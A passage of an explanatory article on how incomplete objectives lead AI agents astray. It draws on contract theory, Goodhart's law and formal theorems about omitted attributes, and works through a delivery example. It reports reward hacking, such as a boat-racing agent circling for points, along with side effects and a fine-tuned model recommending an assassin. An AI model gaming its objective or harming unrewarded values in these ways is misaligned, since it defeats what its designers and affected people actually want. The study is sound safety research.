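# Incomplete objectives for AI agents that can change their environment: when incentives break and how to limit the damage

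## Why every objective given to an AI agent leaves something out

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in pursuit of an objective. The objective may be a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation), a test, a score or a written instruction. The person who supplies it nearly always cares about more than it covers. For example, a company that rewards a delivery robot for speed also cares about the people on the pavement. An objective is incomplete if it leaves out part of what its designer values, and an agent can do very well on such an objective while making the designer worse off. The danger is greatest when the agent can change its surroundings, because it can then create situations the designer never considered.

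Economists and lawyers have for decades studied a closely related problem, the incomplete contract, which does not settle what should happen in every situation that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two problems, and the economists' terms apply to both. An *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, which is a person or organization. With AI, the principal is usually the designer and the agent is the AI system.

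### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

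The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

OpenAI's researchers are the principal here, and the trained program is the agent. *True utility*, written U, is how good a state of the world is by the principal's values. In this game, U depends on whether the boat finishes, how fast, and in what place. Each of these features is an *attribute*. The *proxy objective* is the objective the agent trained on. Here it is the score, which captures only part of U. Finishing is an *omitted attribute* because the score does not depend on it.

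DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which makes learning easier by rewarding steps on the way to a goal. These points changed the best available strategy from finishing the race to going in circles, so nothing malfunctioned when the agent circled. A more capable learner might have started circling in the lagoon sooner.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy objective without achieving what the principal wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software-writing agents, points out that it requires neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions both the boat and an electronic circuit, produced by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. *Goodhart's law* is the older and broader observation that a measure which tracks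 a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimize for the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), cited in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it.

The boat's behavior looks easy to fix once the circling has shown what the score left out. OpenAI suggested training on human demonstrations, and thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. But a designer needs to know what is missing beforehand, and for an agent outside a video game, the list is much longer than "finish the race".

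### The complete contract and the real one

Economists use the term *complete contingent contract* for an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. On Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, such a contract matches the agent's incentives perfectly to the principal's objective. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), uses the term a little more loosely: a complete contract covers everything that can ever happen, although the agent may still hide effort or information. Hart adds that actual contracts are ambiguous and omit things that matter. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out that the farmer need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas, though both parties intend these exceptions.

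One reason is that people cannot think of everything. Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain so many impurities that purity is hard to specify in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. Someone writing a reward function has the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot learns to carry boxes across a room without obstacles. When it is put to work in a real room, there is a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends on boxes and not on vases. This is a *side effect*,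 a change the agent makes to something its objective does not mention.

Thinking and drafting also cost money. Parties to a contract leave out contingencies they could have covered, because the event is unlikely and the clause is expensive, and engineers deploy a reward function knowing that another month of work would uncover more cases. In *More Is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) doubt that cost fully explains these gaps. Few contracts in 2020 had a pandemic clause, which is understandable, but they knew of no evidence that parties rushed to add one afterwards, when a pandemic was no longer unimaginable and did not seem too hard to describe. They argue that a term written for one event becomes a reference point in arguments about other events, which makes renegotiation harder. This explanation relies on parties feeling short-changed, which has no obvious counterpart in reward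 design.

Other terms stay out of a contract because nobody could enforce them. The buyer and seller may both know that the work was poor, but neither can prove it to a court at reasonable cost. Sometimes the parties can't describe what they want unambiguously. Similarly, AI designers leave out rewards that no known technique can train an agent on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. Engineers can reasonably reward it for arriving as fast as possible without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for accommodating other drivers to keep traffic flowing.

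Some gaps are deliberate. Parties to a contract who expect to know more next year may sign an incomplete one now and plan to renegotiate it, or leave a court to fill the gaps. Designers do the same when they release an agent and intend to adjust its reward as they learn. Whether this is sensible depends on how much damage the agent can do before the adjustment, and on whether the designers would have learned more by waiting.

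Some economists doubt that such gaps do much harm. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who cannot describe or even foresee the possible states can still contract optimally, provided they can assign probabilities to their future payoffs. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, illustrates the point with a research unit that works for a customer. The unit's effort determines the probability that it produces an invention worth V to the customer. Nobody can describe the invention in advance, because the unit's job is to discover it. But the contract can let the unit describe the invention at the end, and let the customer either accept it and pay λV, where λ is between 0 and 1, or reject it and pay nothing. If the two cannot renegotiate, they can set any reward they could have set for an invention described in advance. If they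 can renegotiate, the customer may reject a good invention and then bargain over it, and no contract can give the unit more than half of V.

Human approval of an AI agent's finished work has much the same form, and it solves part of the problem. But the principal must be able to recognize value on sight, and refusal must leave the principal little worse off. A customer who turns down a useless blueprint is back where she started, but if a robot has broken a vase, its designer can't undo the damage by withholding the reward.

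### An agent without interests of its own

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out a weakness in their own comparison with contracts. A human agent has her own interests, so the principal has to give her a reason to put his goals first, and most of contract theory is about the cost of doing so. An AI agent gets its goal from the designer, so in principle the two start with the same goal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that conflicting interests between people are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, because what one side cannot observe also matters. An AI agent, by contrast, has no inherent values, LaCroix argues, and its goals diverge from the designer's because nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly.

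The shared start ends once training begins, because the agent then acts on the reward function as written. Where that function differs from U, the agent and the designer can each do well by their own measure at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems weakly strategic and reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people.

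A designer chooses an agent's objective, but training may give the agent a different goal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that machine learning makes the goals of present-day agents opaque, so that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a language model that, after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code, also recommended that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. An agent can therefore depart from U because the objective omits something or because training instilled a different goal. A better objective helps with the first problem but may not help with the second. The designer does have one advantage over an employer, because the performance measure itself can be inspected. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the measure's structure as uniquely transparent in AI.

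A human agent's own interests can also help fill gaps in an objective. A person with a contract to carry boxes walks around a vase because if she broke it, she would expect to pay for it, lose the job, or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the term that her contract lacks. The box-moving robot has none of these incentives. Current agents have picked up broad knowledge in training, presumably including knowledge about vases, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* warns against assuming that they will recover what the specification omits or apply it reliably.

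### Situations that the agent brings about

The usual account of contracts assumes that the chance of a surprise doesn't depend on who would gain from it. *Incomplete Markets* (2023) recounts that economists' standard model of uncertainty makes goods and payments depend on "states of nature". In the simplest version, the state is set by nature, so a hurricane is no more likely because a pea farmer would earn more if it came. This can make it reasonable to leave a rare event out of a contract. Suppose an uncovered situation would cost the principal 1,000 and comes up once in 10,000 deliveries. The expected loss is 0.1 per delivery, so a clause that costs more than that per delivery is not worth drafting.

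This calculation fails when an agent can change its environment, because the agent can also change the probability of the uncovered situation. That probability is fixed for the hurricane, but for the boat in the lagoon it depended on how the agent steered, and training favoured whatever steering earned the most points. If an uncovered situation raises the proxy score and the agent can reach it, optimization pushes its probability from one in 10,000 towards one, and the expected loss from 0.1 towards 1,000. Past experience is then a poor guide to how much the gap matters. Almost all human players would try to complete the course, so records of their play would have revealed little about other ways to earn points.

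Many cases involve both chance and incentives. Ash happened to be the impurity that counted, and the mine then took advantage of that. The vase happened to be in the room, but the robot breaks it because the direct path lets it move more boxes in the time available. The robot earns nothing for breaking the vase, but would lose time by going around it.

Economists are familiar with agents who can change how likely an outcome is. Tirole's research unit does so through its effort, and may try to hand over something worthless at the end. AI agents therefore differ from human contractors in degree, but the difference is large. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, AI agents search for omissions systematically and iterate orders of magnitude faster than people do. An agent under training can be expected to find gaps that a human contractor might never notice, if exploiting them increases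 its reward.

### The designer's task

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. They argue this by analogy with contracts rather than proving it, and there are exceptions. Winning is a complete objective for an agent that can only place stones on a Go board and whose designer cares only about winning. For an agent that acts among people, spends money or changes live computer systems, the designer should assume that the objective leaves something out. The designer then needs to find an objective, and limits on how the agent pursues it, that keep U acceptable even when the agent scores very well on the proxy.

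The designer first asks whether an omission from the objective can be ruinous, because the answer determines how much more work the objective needs. A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives conditions under which it is. The designer then chooses what to reward and how strongly, and estimates how much information a safe objective would have to contain. If no practical reward is safe enough, the designer can cap how hard the agent optimizes or restrict its effects on the things the objective omits. Once the agent is at work, the designer has to decide when to revise the objective, how to keep the agent from interfering with its own evaluation, and how far norms, law and written principles can supply the missing terms.

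## Testing whether an omission can ruin the result

Leaving something out of an objective can be nearly harmless. A warehouse company might reward its robots only for moving boxes, even though it also cares about noise and staff safety. Omitting noise hardly matters if the motors can only hum, but omitting safety is far more serious if the robots are heavy enough to hurt people. A designer needs to tell such cases apart before the agent starts work.

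In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) informally described a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", he wrote, and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

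Russell wrote "often", and the blog post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a possible exception, a modest target, which reduces the pressure towards extremes without always removing it. An AI system that must make as many widgets as possible gains from controlling more and more of the world, while one that must make 15 could apparently just make 15. But suppose the designer penalizes the squared error, (v − 15)², and chance events disturb the output v. The expected penalty is then the variance of v plus the square of the average error. Making 15 widgets on average removes only the average error, so the system still has reason to reduce the variance by building spare capacity and taking over its supply chain.

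### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), gives exact conditions under which an omission does serious harm. In their model, a state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal cares about. True utility U rises whenever any attribute rises, and it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps.

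The model represents limited resources with a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. C can be read as the resources a state requires minus the resources available, so a state is feasible only if it requires no more than is available. Once the agent has used all the available resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute k also has a *floor* bₖ, the lowest value it can physically reach.

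The principal can change the world only through the agent. The proxy objective depends on J of the L attributes, where J is less than L because the principal cannot list them all. The main theorems assume that the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. They assume only that the agent starts in some state, moves through feasible states without jumps, and eventually brings its proxy score close to the highest feasible value, or increases it without limit if there is no highest value. The theorems don't depend on the agent's learning algorithm or the route it takes.

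A small example shows how this works, and later sections use it again. A delivery company cares about speed (s₁), reliability (s₂) and the safety of pedestrians (s₃). Its true utility is

U = −(e^(−s₁) + e^(−s₂) + e^(−s₃)),

and its resource constraint is s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 6. U is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. As an attribute grows, further gains matter less. As it falls below zero, the loss grows exponentially.

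The company starts at (1, 1, 4), where deliveries are slow, unreliable and very safe. It rewards its agent for s₁ + s₂ and leaves out s₃. Suppose the agent takes resources from safety and divides them equally between speed and reliability, so it moves along the path (x, x, 6 − 2x).

| Speed and reliability (x) | Safety (s₃) | Proxy (s₁ + s₂) | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.754 |
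| 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.406 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 5 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | −1.10 |
| 4 | −2 | 8 | −7.43 |
| 6 | −6 | 12 | −403 |

Between x = 1 and x = 2, the agent does what the company wants. The starting state had more safety than the company needed, given how slow the deliveries were, and the agent reaches the best feasible state at x = 2. After that, each gain on the proxy lowers true utility, a stage called *overoptimization*. The proxy rises at the same steady rate before and after x = 2, so the company can't find the turning point by watching the proxy. A short trial that ended at x = 2 would make the objective look excellent.

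### Where the agent stops

By Theorem 1, if the agent settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. To prove this, suppose the agent has settled in a state s* where an omitted attribute k is still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering k slightly frees some resources, which the agent can use to raise a rewarded attribute j slightly while staying feasible. The proxy increases with j and does not depend on k, so the new state has a higher proxy score than s*. But a settled agent must be in the state with the highest feasible score, so it can't have settled in s*.

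Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad. That depends on the floor, the lowest level to which pedestrian safety can fall. If the law or the robots' design sets the floor at 1, the agent stops at x = 2.5, where U is −0.53. The company would have preferred x = 2, but it is still better off than at the start, when U was −0.754. A floor of exactly 2 would stop the agent at the best feasible state. If the floor is below about 0.46, the company ends up worse off than if it had never used the agent.

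### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete proxy is sure to do great harm. For any level of utility u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly* if it is certain to bring U down to u or below, whatever route the agent takes. (If the agent's proxy score only approaches its maximum from time to time, U may recover in between, but it keeps falling back.) The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

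- For every u, the feasible states with U ≥ u form a compact set.
- For every u, every proxy of the kind described above and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor bₖ is below B.

A set of states is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. These sets always include their boundaries because U and C are continuous, so they are compact as long as they don't stretch to infinity. In practice, this means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either infeasible or leads to a state with utility below u.

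The delivery example meets this condition. If a state has U of at least −10, none of the three exponential terms can exceed 10, so no attribute can be below about −2.3. If two attributes are at least −2.3, the budget leaves at most 10.6 for the third. Every attribute in these states therefore lies between about −2.3 and 10.6. The same reasoning works for any other level u.

The proof that compactness leads to harm begins by fixing a level u, a proxy and an omitted attribute k, and leaves the floor of k undecided for now.

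1. Look at the feasible states with U of at least u. If there are none, every state the agent can reach is already worse than u.
2. If there are some, one of them has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function always has a maximum on a compact set. Call this state s*.
3. Starting from s*, lower k slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The agent can do this if the floor of k is low enough.
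4. The new state has a higher proxy score than s*, and so a higher score than every state with U of at least u.
5. The agent's score approaches the highest feasible value, so it eventually exceeds the score of s*. When it does, U must be below u.

In the delivery example, a safety floor below about −2.3 guarantees that U ends up below −10. The floor has to be below about −6.9 for U to end up below −1,000.

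Under the theorem, for any level of harm there is a floor low enough to guarantee it. In a real deployment, the floors are already fixed, and they limit how much harm is possible. The theorem therefore requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough. The paper's abstract could be misread as saying that every omission is ruinous, because it refers to conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy indefinitely "leads to arbitrarily low overall utility".

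The theorem also works in the opposite direction, but there it shows only that some incomplete proxy escapes the guarantee of harm, not that all of them do. If the set is not compact for some u, acceptable states stretch to infinity in at least one attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then construct one proxy and one route on which the proxy rises as far as it can while U keeps returning to at least u. For example, when an attribute can grow without limit at an acceptable level of utility, their proxy rewards that attribute alone.

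Suppose the delivery company has the same budget, but its true utility is U = 3s₁ + 3s₂ + s₃, so that every unit of an attribute is worth the same however much the company already has. If the company leaves out safety and the agent moves along (x, x, 6 − 2x), U equals 6 + 4x and rises without limit as x grows. The omission does no harm because this company really would prefer to give up all its safety. But if the company rewards only s₃, leaving out speed and reliability, and the agent takes equally from both, U equals 18 − 2s₃ and falls without limit as s₃ grows. When compactness fails, one omission can therefore be harmless and another ruinous for the same company with the same budget, so the designer still has to examine the particular proxy.

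The blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that some behavior that looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law is optimal for the stated reward. It also argues that people fear extreme outcomes because they know something about their own values that the reward leaves out, such as diminishing returns.

### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a condition closer to what a designer might know. The *sensitivity* of an attribute, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), is the gain in true utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. They describe it as how much the principal cares about the attribute in the current state.

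In the delivery example, a unit of any attribute takes the same amount of resources, so the sensitivity of attribute i is e^(−sᵢ). At the start, speed has a sensitivity of 0.37 and safety only 0.02, so moving resources from safety to speed is a good trade. At x = 2, all three sensitivities are 0.14, and no small trade helps. At x = 3, safety has a sensitivity of 1 and speed only 0.05. The agent is now giving up about twenty times as much value as it gains, and its proxy score is still rising.

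Proposition 1 states that the sets in Theorem 2 are compact if three conditions hold:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and it eventually approaches zero.
- U and C are both additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- An extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

To see why, suppose the world keeps moving in a fixed direction. At least one attribute must fall while others rise, because otherwise costs would grow until the budget ran out. The sensitivity of the rising attributes eventually drops below some number b, while that of the falling ones stays above a larger number a. Each unit of resources moved from the falling attributes to the rising ones then adds less than b to utility and removes more than a. The minimum cost ensures that the falling attributes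 keep freeing resources, so the net losses keep adding up, and utility eventually falls below any level.

Diminishing returns are common, so the condition on sensitivity is often plausible. Separability is less plausible, because the value of one attribute often depends on another. For example, fast delivery is worth little if the parcel arrives broken. One of the referees for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* called separability "an incredibly strong assumption" and wanted it written out in the paper's formulas. Separability is only part of a sufficient condition, so an omission may still be ruinous without it, but the designer then has to assess compactness another way.

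### When the theorem does not apply

Harm is no longer guaranteed if the floors are high. Physics can set a floor, since a shelf can't hold fewer than zero items, but so can limits on what the agent can affect. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, the essay Russell was responding to, argues that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, much more than in the algorithm behind it. He concludes that talk of dangerous AI is a distraction. In the model, he is right that actuators matter, because they determine how far an omitted attribute can fall. Pedestrian safety has a much higher floor when a program can only suggest delivery routes to a human driver than when it steers the vehicle. But the algorithm also matters, because it determines whether the agent reaches the floor.

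The guarantee also fails if the attributes do not compete for resources. Suppose speed and reliability in the delivery example share a budget of 6, while safety has its own budget of 4 that the agent can't spend on anything else. The agent then has no reason to reduce safety. It ends at (3, 3, 4), where U is −0.12, far better than the best state under the shared budget. The model rules this case out by assuming that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others.

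Before relying on this exception, a designer should think broadly about what counts as a resource. For the robot that knocked over the vase, the resource was time. Attributes that seem unrelated can also compete for attention, computing power, storage space or staff hours. Even without competition, the agent has no reason to protect the omitted attribute and may damage it by accident.

A third exception is an omitted attribute that rises together with the rewarded ones. If faster delivery required better brakes, and better brakes made pedestrians safer, rewarding speed would also increase safety. The model excludes such a connection because its agent can always lower safety without changing speed or reliability. The blog post *All I know is Goodhart* gives an odd example of a wrong proxy that works fairly well. The true utility in the example is twice the number of pieces of metal produced,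 minus the number of real nails. An agent that optimizes a somewhat different proxy still increases this utility massively, although less than it could have. The post adds that people who worry about Goodhart's law do not usually have such utilities in mind.

Such connections can break under optimization, as the link between points and progress did in CoastRunners. A designer can rely on a connection only if there is a reason the agent cannot raise one attribute without the other.

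### A decline without ruin

The paper's main example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes can be at most 100. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

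A calculation with round numbers shows how large the decline can be. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. The best feasible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement quality passes through this state and ends with those two at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The total is then 14.1, about 12 percent below the start. Rewarding any other pair gives the same final total.

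This example therefore shows overoptimization, but not unlimited ruin. No attribute can go below −10, because its square would then exceed 100, and the total can't go below −20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The sets of states are indeed compact, but the model also requires C to rise with every attribute, and a square rises only above zero. Below zero, reducing diversity further would use up attention instead of freeing it, so the agent has no reason to do it. Real recommendation systems may do far more damage, but this example can't establish that. To show that an omission is ruinous, a designer needs a reason to think that the omitted attribute can fall a long way and that the loss keeps growing as it falls.

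### How much the theorem proves

The four referees who reviewed *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for NeurIPS in 2020 found no errors in the proofs, though not all of them checked every step. They questioned the assumptions. One argued that the results depend heavily on the requirement that U and C rise with every attribute, and are simpler than they look. This referee paraphrased Theorem 2 as the claim that moving very far must eventually do great harm unless one can move very far without doing great harm. Another thought it obvious that a user can lose a lot when the objective covers only some attributes, and complained that the paper did not connect its model to reinforcement learning.

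The paraphrase is a little unfair, because the theorem also shows that the harm occurs for every incomplete proxy and every route. But the referee is right that most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the real world satisfies the assumptions, and the mathematics can't help with that. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses a similar difficulty on a larger scale. It credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with formalizing the intuition that omitted preferences can be catastrophic when an AI system makes optimal use of resources, but adds that neither they nor other researchers on Goodhart's law had asked which models would be informative about extinction.

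A third referee rejected the setup because it assumes an agent that can carry out any task. The referee argued that engineers build systems for specific tasks and test each objective before use. That was a reasonable description of most AI in 2020, but it fits less well now that companies give general-purpose agents access to browsers, email and live software. The objection still holds for narrow systems, and the model can account for it, because a system with few available actions usually can't push omitted attributes very low. The same referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers can represent human preferences, because people's values change and some of their goals are hard to compare. This objection is harder to answer, and it affects any method that begins by writing down U.

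The assumption that the agent optimizes the proxy completely is also open to doubt. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah praised the paper for formalizing several important ideas, but added that he does not much like the general picture in which AI risk comes from utility maximizers with the wrong reward function. He thought this was probably a minority view. If he is right, many agents will stop well before they reach the floor. In the delivery example, stopping anywhere between x = 1 and x = 2.77 leaves the company better off than at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the paper among works on limiting optimization power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves propose holding the omitted attributes constant or updating the proxy as the agent works.

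### Ruin without an omission

An objective can include every attribute people care about and still lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper's main theorem is that a catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier is catastrophic by people's own values.

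In the delivery example, every state that uses the whole budget lies on the frontier, including (6, 6, −6), where U is −403. The company could easily write a proxy that leads there, such as s₁ + s₂ + 0.9s₃, which gives safety almost as much weight as each of the other attributes. Each unit the agent moves from safety to speed raises this proxy by 0.1, so the agent pushes safety to its floor, just as if the company had left it out. Adding an attribute to the objective therefore doesn't protect it if the agent can always gain by trading it away.

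*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error in the reward can ruin the result. In its example, an agent can earn a large reward M by reaching a final goal, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designer mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for being at an intermediate step, which is useful only as a way to the goal. The agent can stay at that step and collect the smaller reward repeatedly, which gives a higher average reward than going on to the goal. It therefore never reaches the goal, even though the objective includes the goal and rewards it twenty times as much as the intermediate step.

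El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study error in the measure rather than competition for resources. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats the gap between the measure and the true goal as a random quantity and proves that the outcome of optimization depends critically on the gap's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. The strong form is more likely when the distribution has a long tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which summarizes this work, adds that in the worst case the expected value of the true goal falls without limit.

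El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when very large values of both the goal and the error are rare. They also give an example in which only the error has a heavy tail and overoptimization occurs.

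This gives designers a second test, which can use data. If they can measure the true value of a sample of outcomes, they can compare it with the proxy score and see how large the errors get. The test can miss the errors that matter most, because a sample of ordinary outcomes contains few extreme errors and an optimizing agent looks for exactly those. Finding no large errors is therefore modest evidence that the objective is safe, but finding several is a strong reason not to use it.

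### Questions for the designer

A designer can go through the following questions before using an objective. Answering them requires a rough idea of how bad things would be if an omitted attribute fell very low, but not an exact formula for U.

- Which things that the principal cares about does the proxy not depend on? The list should include things that human workers normally take care of without being told, such as not hurting anyone.
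- How low could each omitted attribute fall, given everything the agent can touch? If the principal would still be better off than without the agent, even with all of them at their lowest, the omissions cannot ruin the result.
- Could the agent gain anything by letting an omitted attribute fall? The designer should consider time, money, attention, space and computing power.
- If an omitted attribute has so far risen together with the rewarded ones, what keeps them together? A past correlation is not enough if the agent can find a way to raise one without the other.
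- As the agent continues, do its gains matter less to the principal while the losses matter more? If so, good results early on say little about later ones.
- For the attributes the proxy does include, could the agent still raise its score by trading one of them away completely?
- How far is the agent able to push the proxy, and will anyone measure the omitted attributes while it does so? If an omitted attribute can fall to a disastrous level and the agent gains from lowering it, the designer should not let the agent optimize the objective without further limits.

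## Choosing what to reward and how strongly

A designer who finds a dangerous gap in an objective can try to reward something closer to true utility, or can keep the same reward and make it weaker. Employers face the same choice when they decide what to pay bonuses for and how large to make them. Economists have worked out when a weak bonus is better than a strong one. Their results on what to measure apply fairly well to AI agents, but their advice on the size of the reward mostly doesn't, because it depends on workers disliking effort.

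### When a fixed wage is best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Most economic models of incentives had only one task, so they could not represent this objection. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks and showed that the opponents could be right.

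In one of their examples, a contractor remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail or gives helpful advice. The contractor divides her time between care (t₁) and speed (t₂), and the burden on her depends only on the total. The model's two important assumptions are that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor takes no care, and that the contractor is willing to work up to some limit without a bonus because people take some pleasure in their work.

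Suppose the limit is eight hours a day, and a day's work is worth $100 × √(t₁t₂) to the owner. On a fixed wage, the contractor does not mind how she divides her time, so the owner can ask for four hours of each and get work worth $400. If the owner then adds a bonus of one cent for each hour spent on speed, the contractor forgoes a cent for every hour she spends on care, so she spends all her time on speed and the work is worth nothing. This happens even though the bonus is far too small to make her work noticeably longer. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1, the best linear pay rule (a fixed sum plus a fixed rate for measured performance) sets the rate to zero in such cases, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

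Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial projects are more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check quality, and a bonus for speed is less likely to reduce it. Another plausible explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design, which would void the bonus clause.

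The best bonus is usually not exactly zero if the tasks are imperfect substitutes. For an agent who does not mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder further effort on the unmeasured task becomes as the agent does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate is 0.5. If C₁₂ equals C₂₂, the best rate is zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is above 1. A school should therefore pay more for test scores if drilling basic skills also makes it easier to teach writing, and less if the two compete for the teacher's time.

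### The direction of a measure

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Distortion matters more when the objective is incomplete. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) reviews several models that leave out the agent's dislike of risk, including some of what he calls "get what you pay for" problems. We can use a simple model without risk to show how large a loss a distorted measure causes.

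Suppose the delivery company hires a human courier, who chooses how much effort to put into speed, reliability and safety, written as a = (a₁, a₂, a₃). The value to the company is v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃. The company can measure only p·a, and it pays the courier b for each unit of it. Effort costs the courier ½(a·a), so each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the last.

1. The courier maximizes b(p·a) − ½(a·a), and therefore chooses a = bp.
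2. The surplus, which is the true value minus the cost of the effort, is then b(v·p) − ½b²(p·p).
3. The surplus is highest when b = (v·p) ÷ (p·p).
4. With this b, the surplus is (v·p)² ÷ (2 p·p). This equals ½|v|²cos²θ, where |v|² is v·v and θ is the angle between v and p.

If the company could measure true value directly, the courier would choose a = v and the surplus would be ½|v|². The factor cos²θ is therefore the share of the possible surplus that the company keeps when it has only the measure. It depends on the direction of p, not its length. If every entry in p were ten times larger, the company would pay a tenth as much per unit and get the same surplus.

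Suppose the company values the three tasks equally, so v = (1, 1, 1), but the measure leaves out safety, so p = (1, 1, 0). Then v·p and p·p are both 2, the best strength is 1, and the surplus is 1.0. A perfect measure would give a surplus of 1.5, so the company loses a third of what was possible. A full-strength bonus is still best, because paying for speed and reliability does not make the courier less safe in this model. Including safety at half its proper weight, with p = (1, 1, 0.5), raises the surplus to 1.39.

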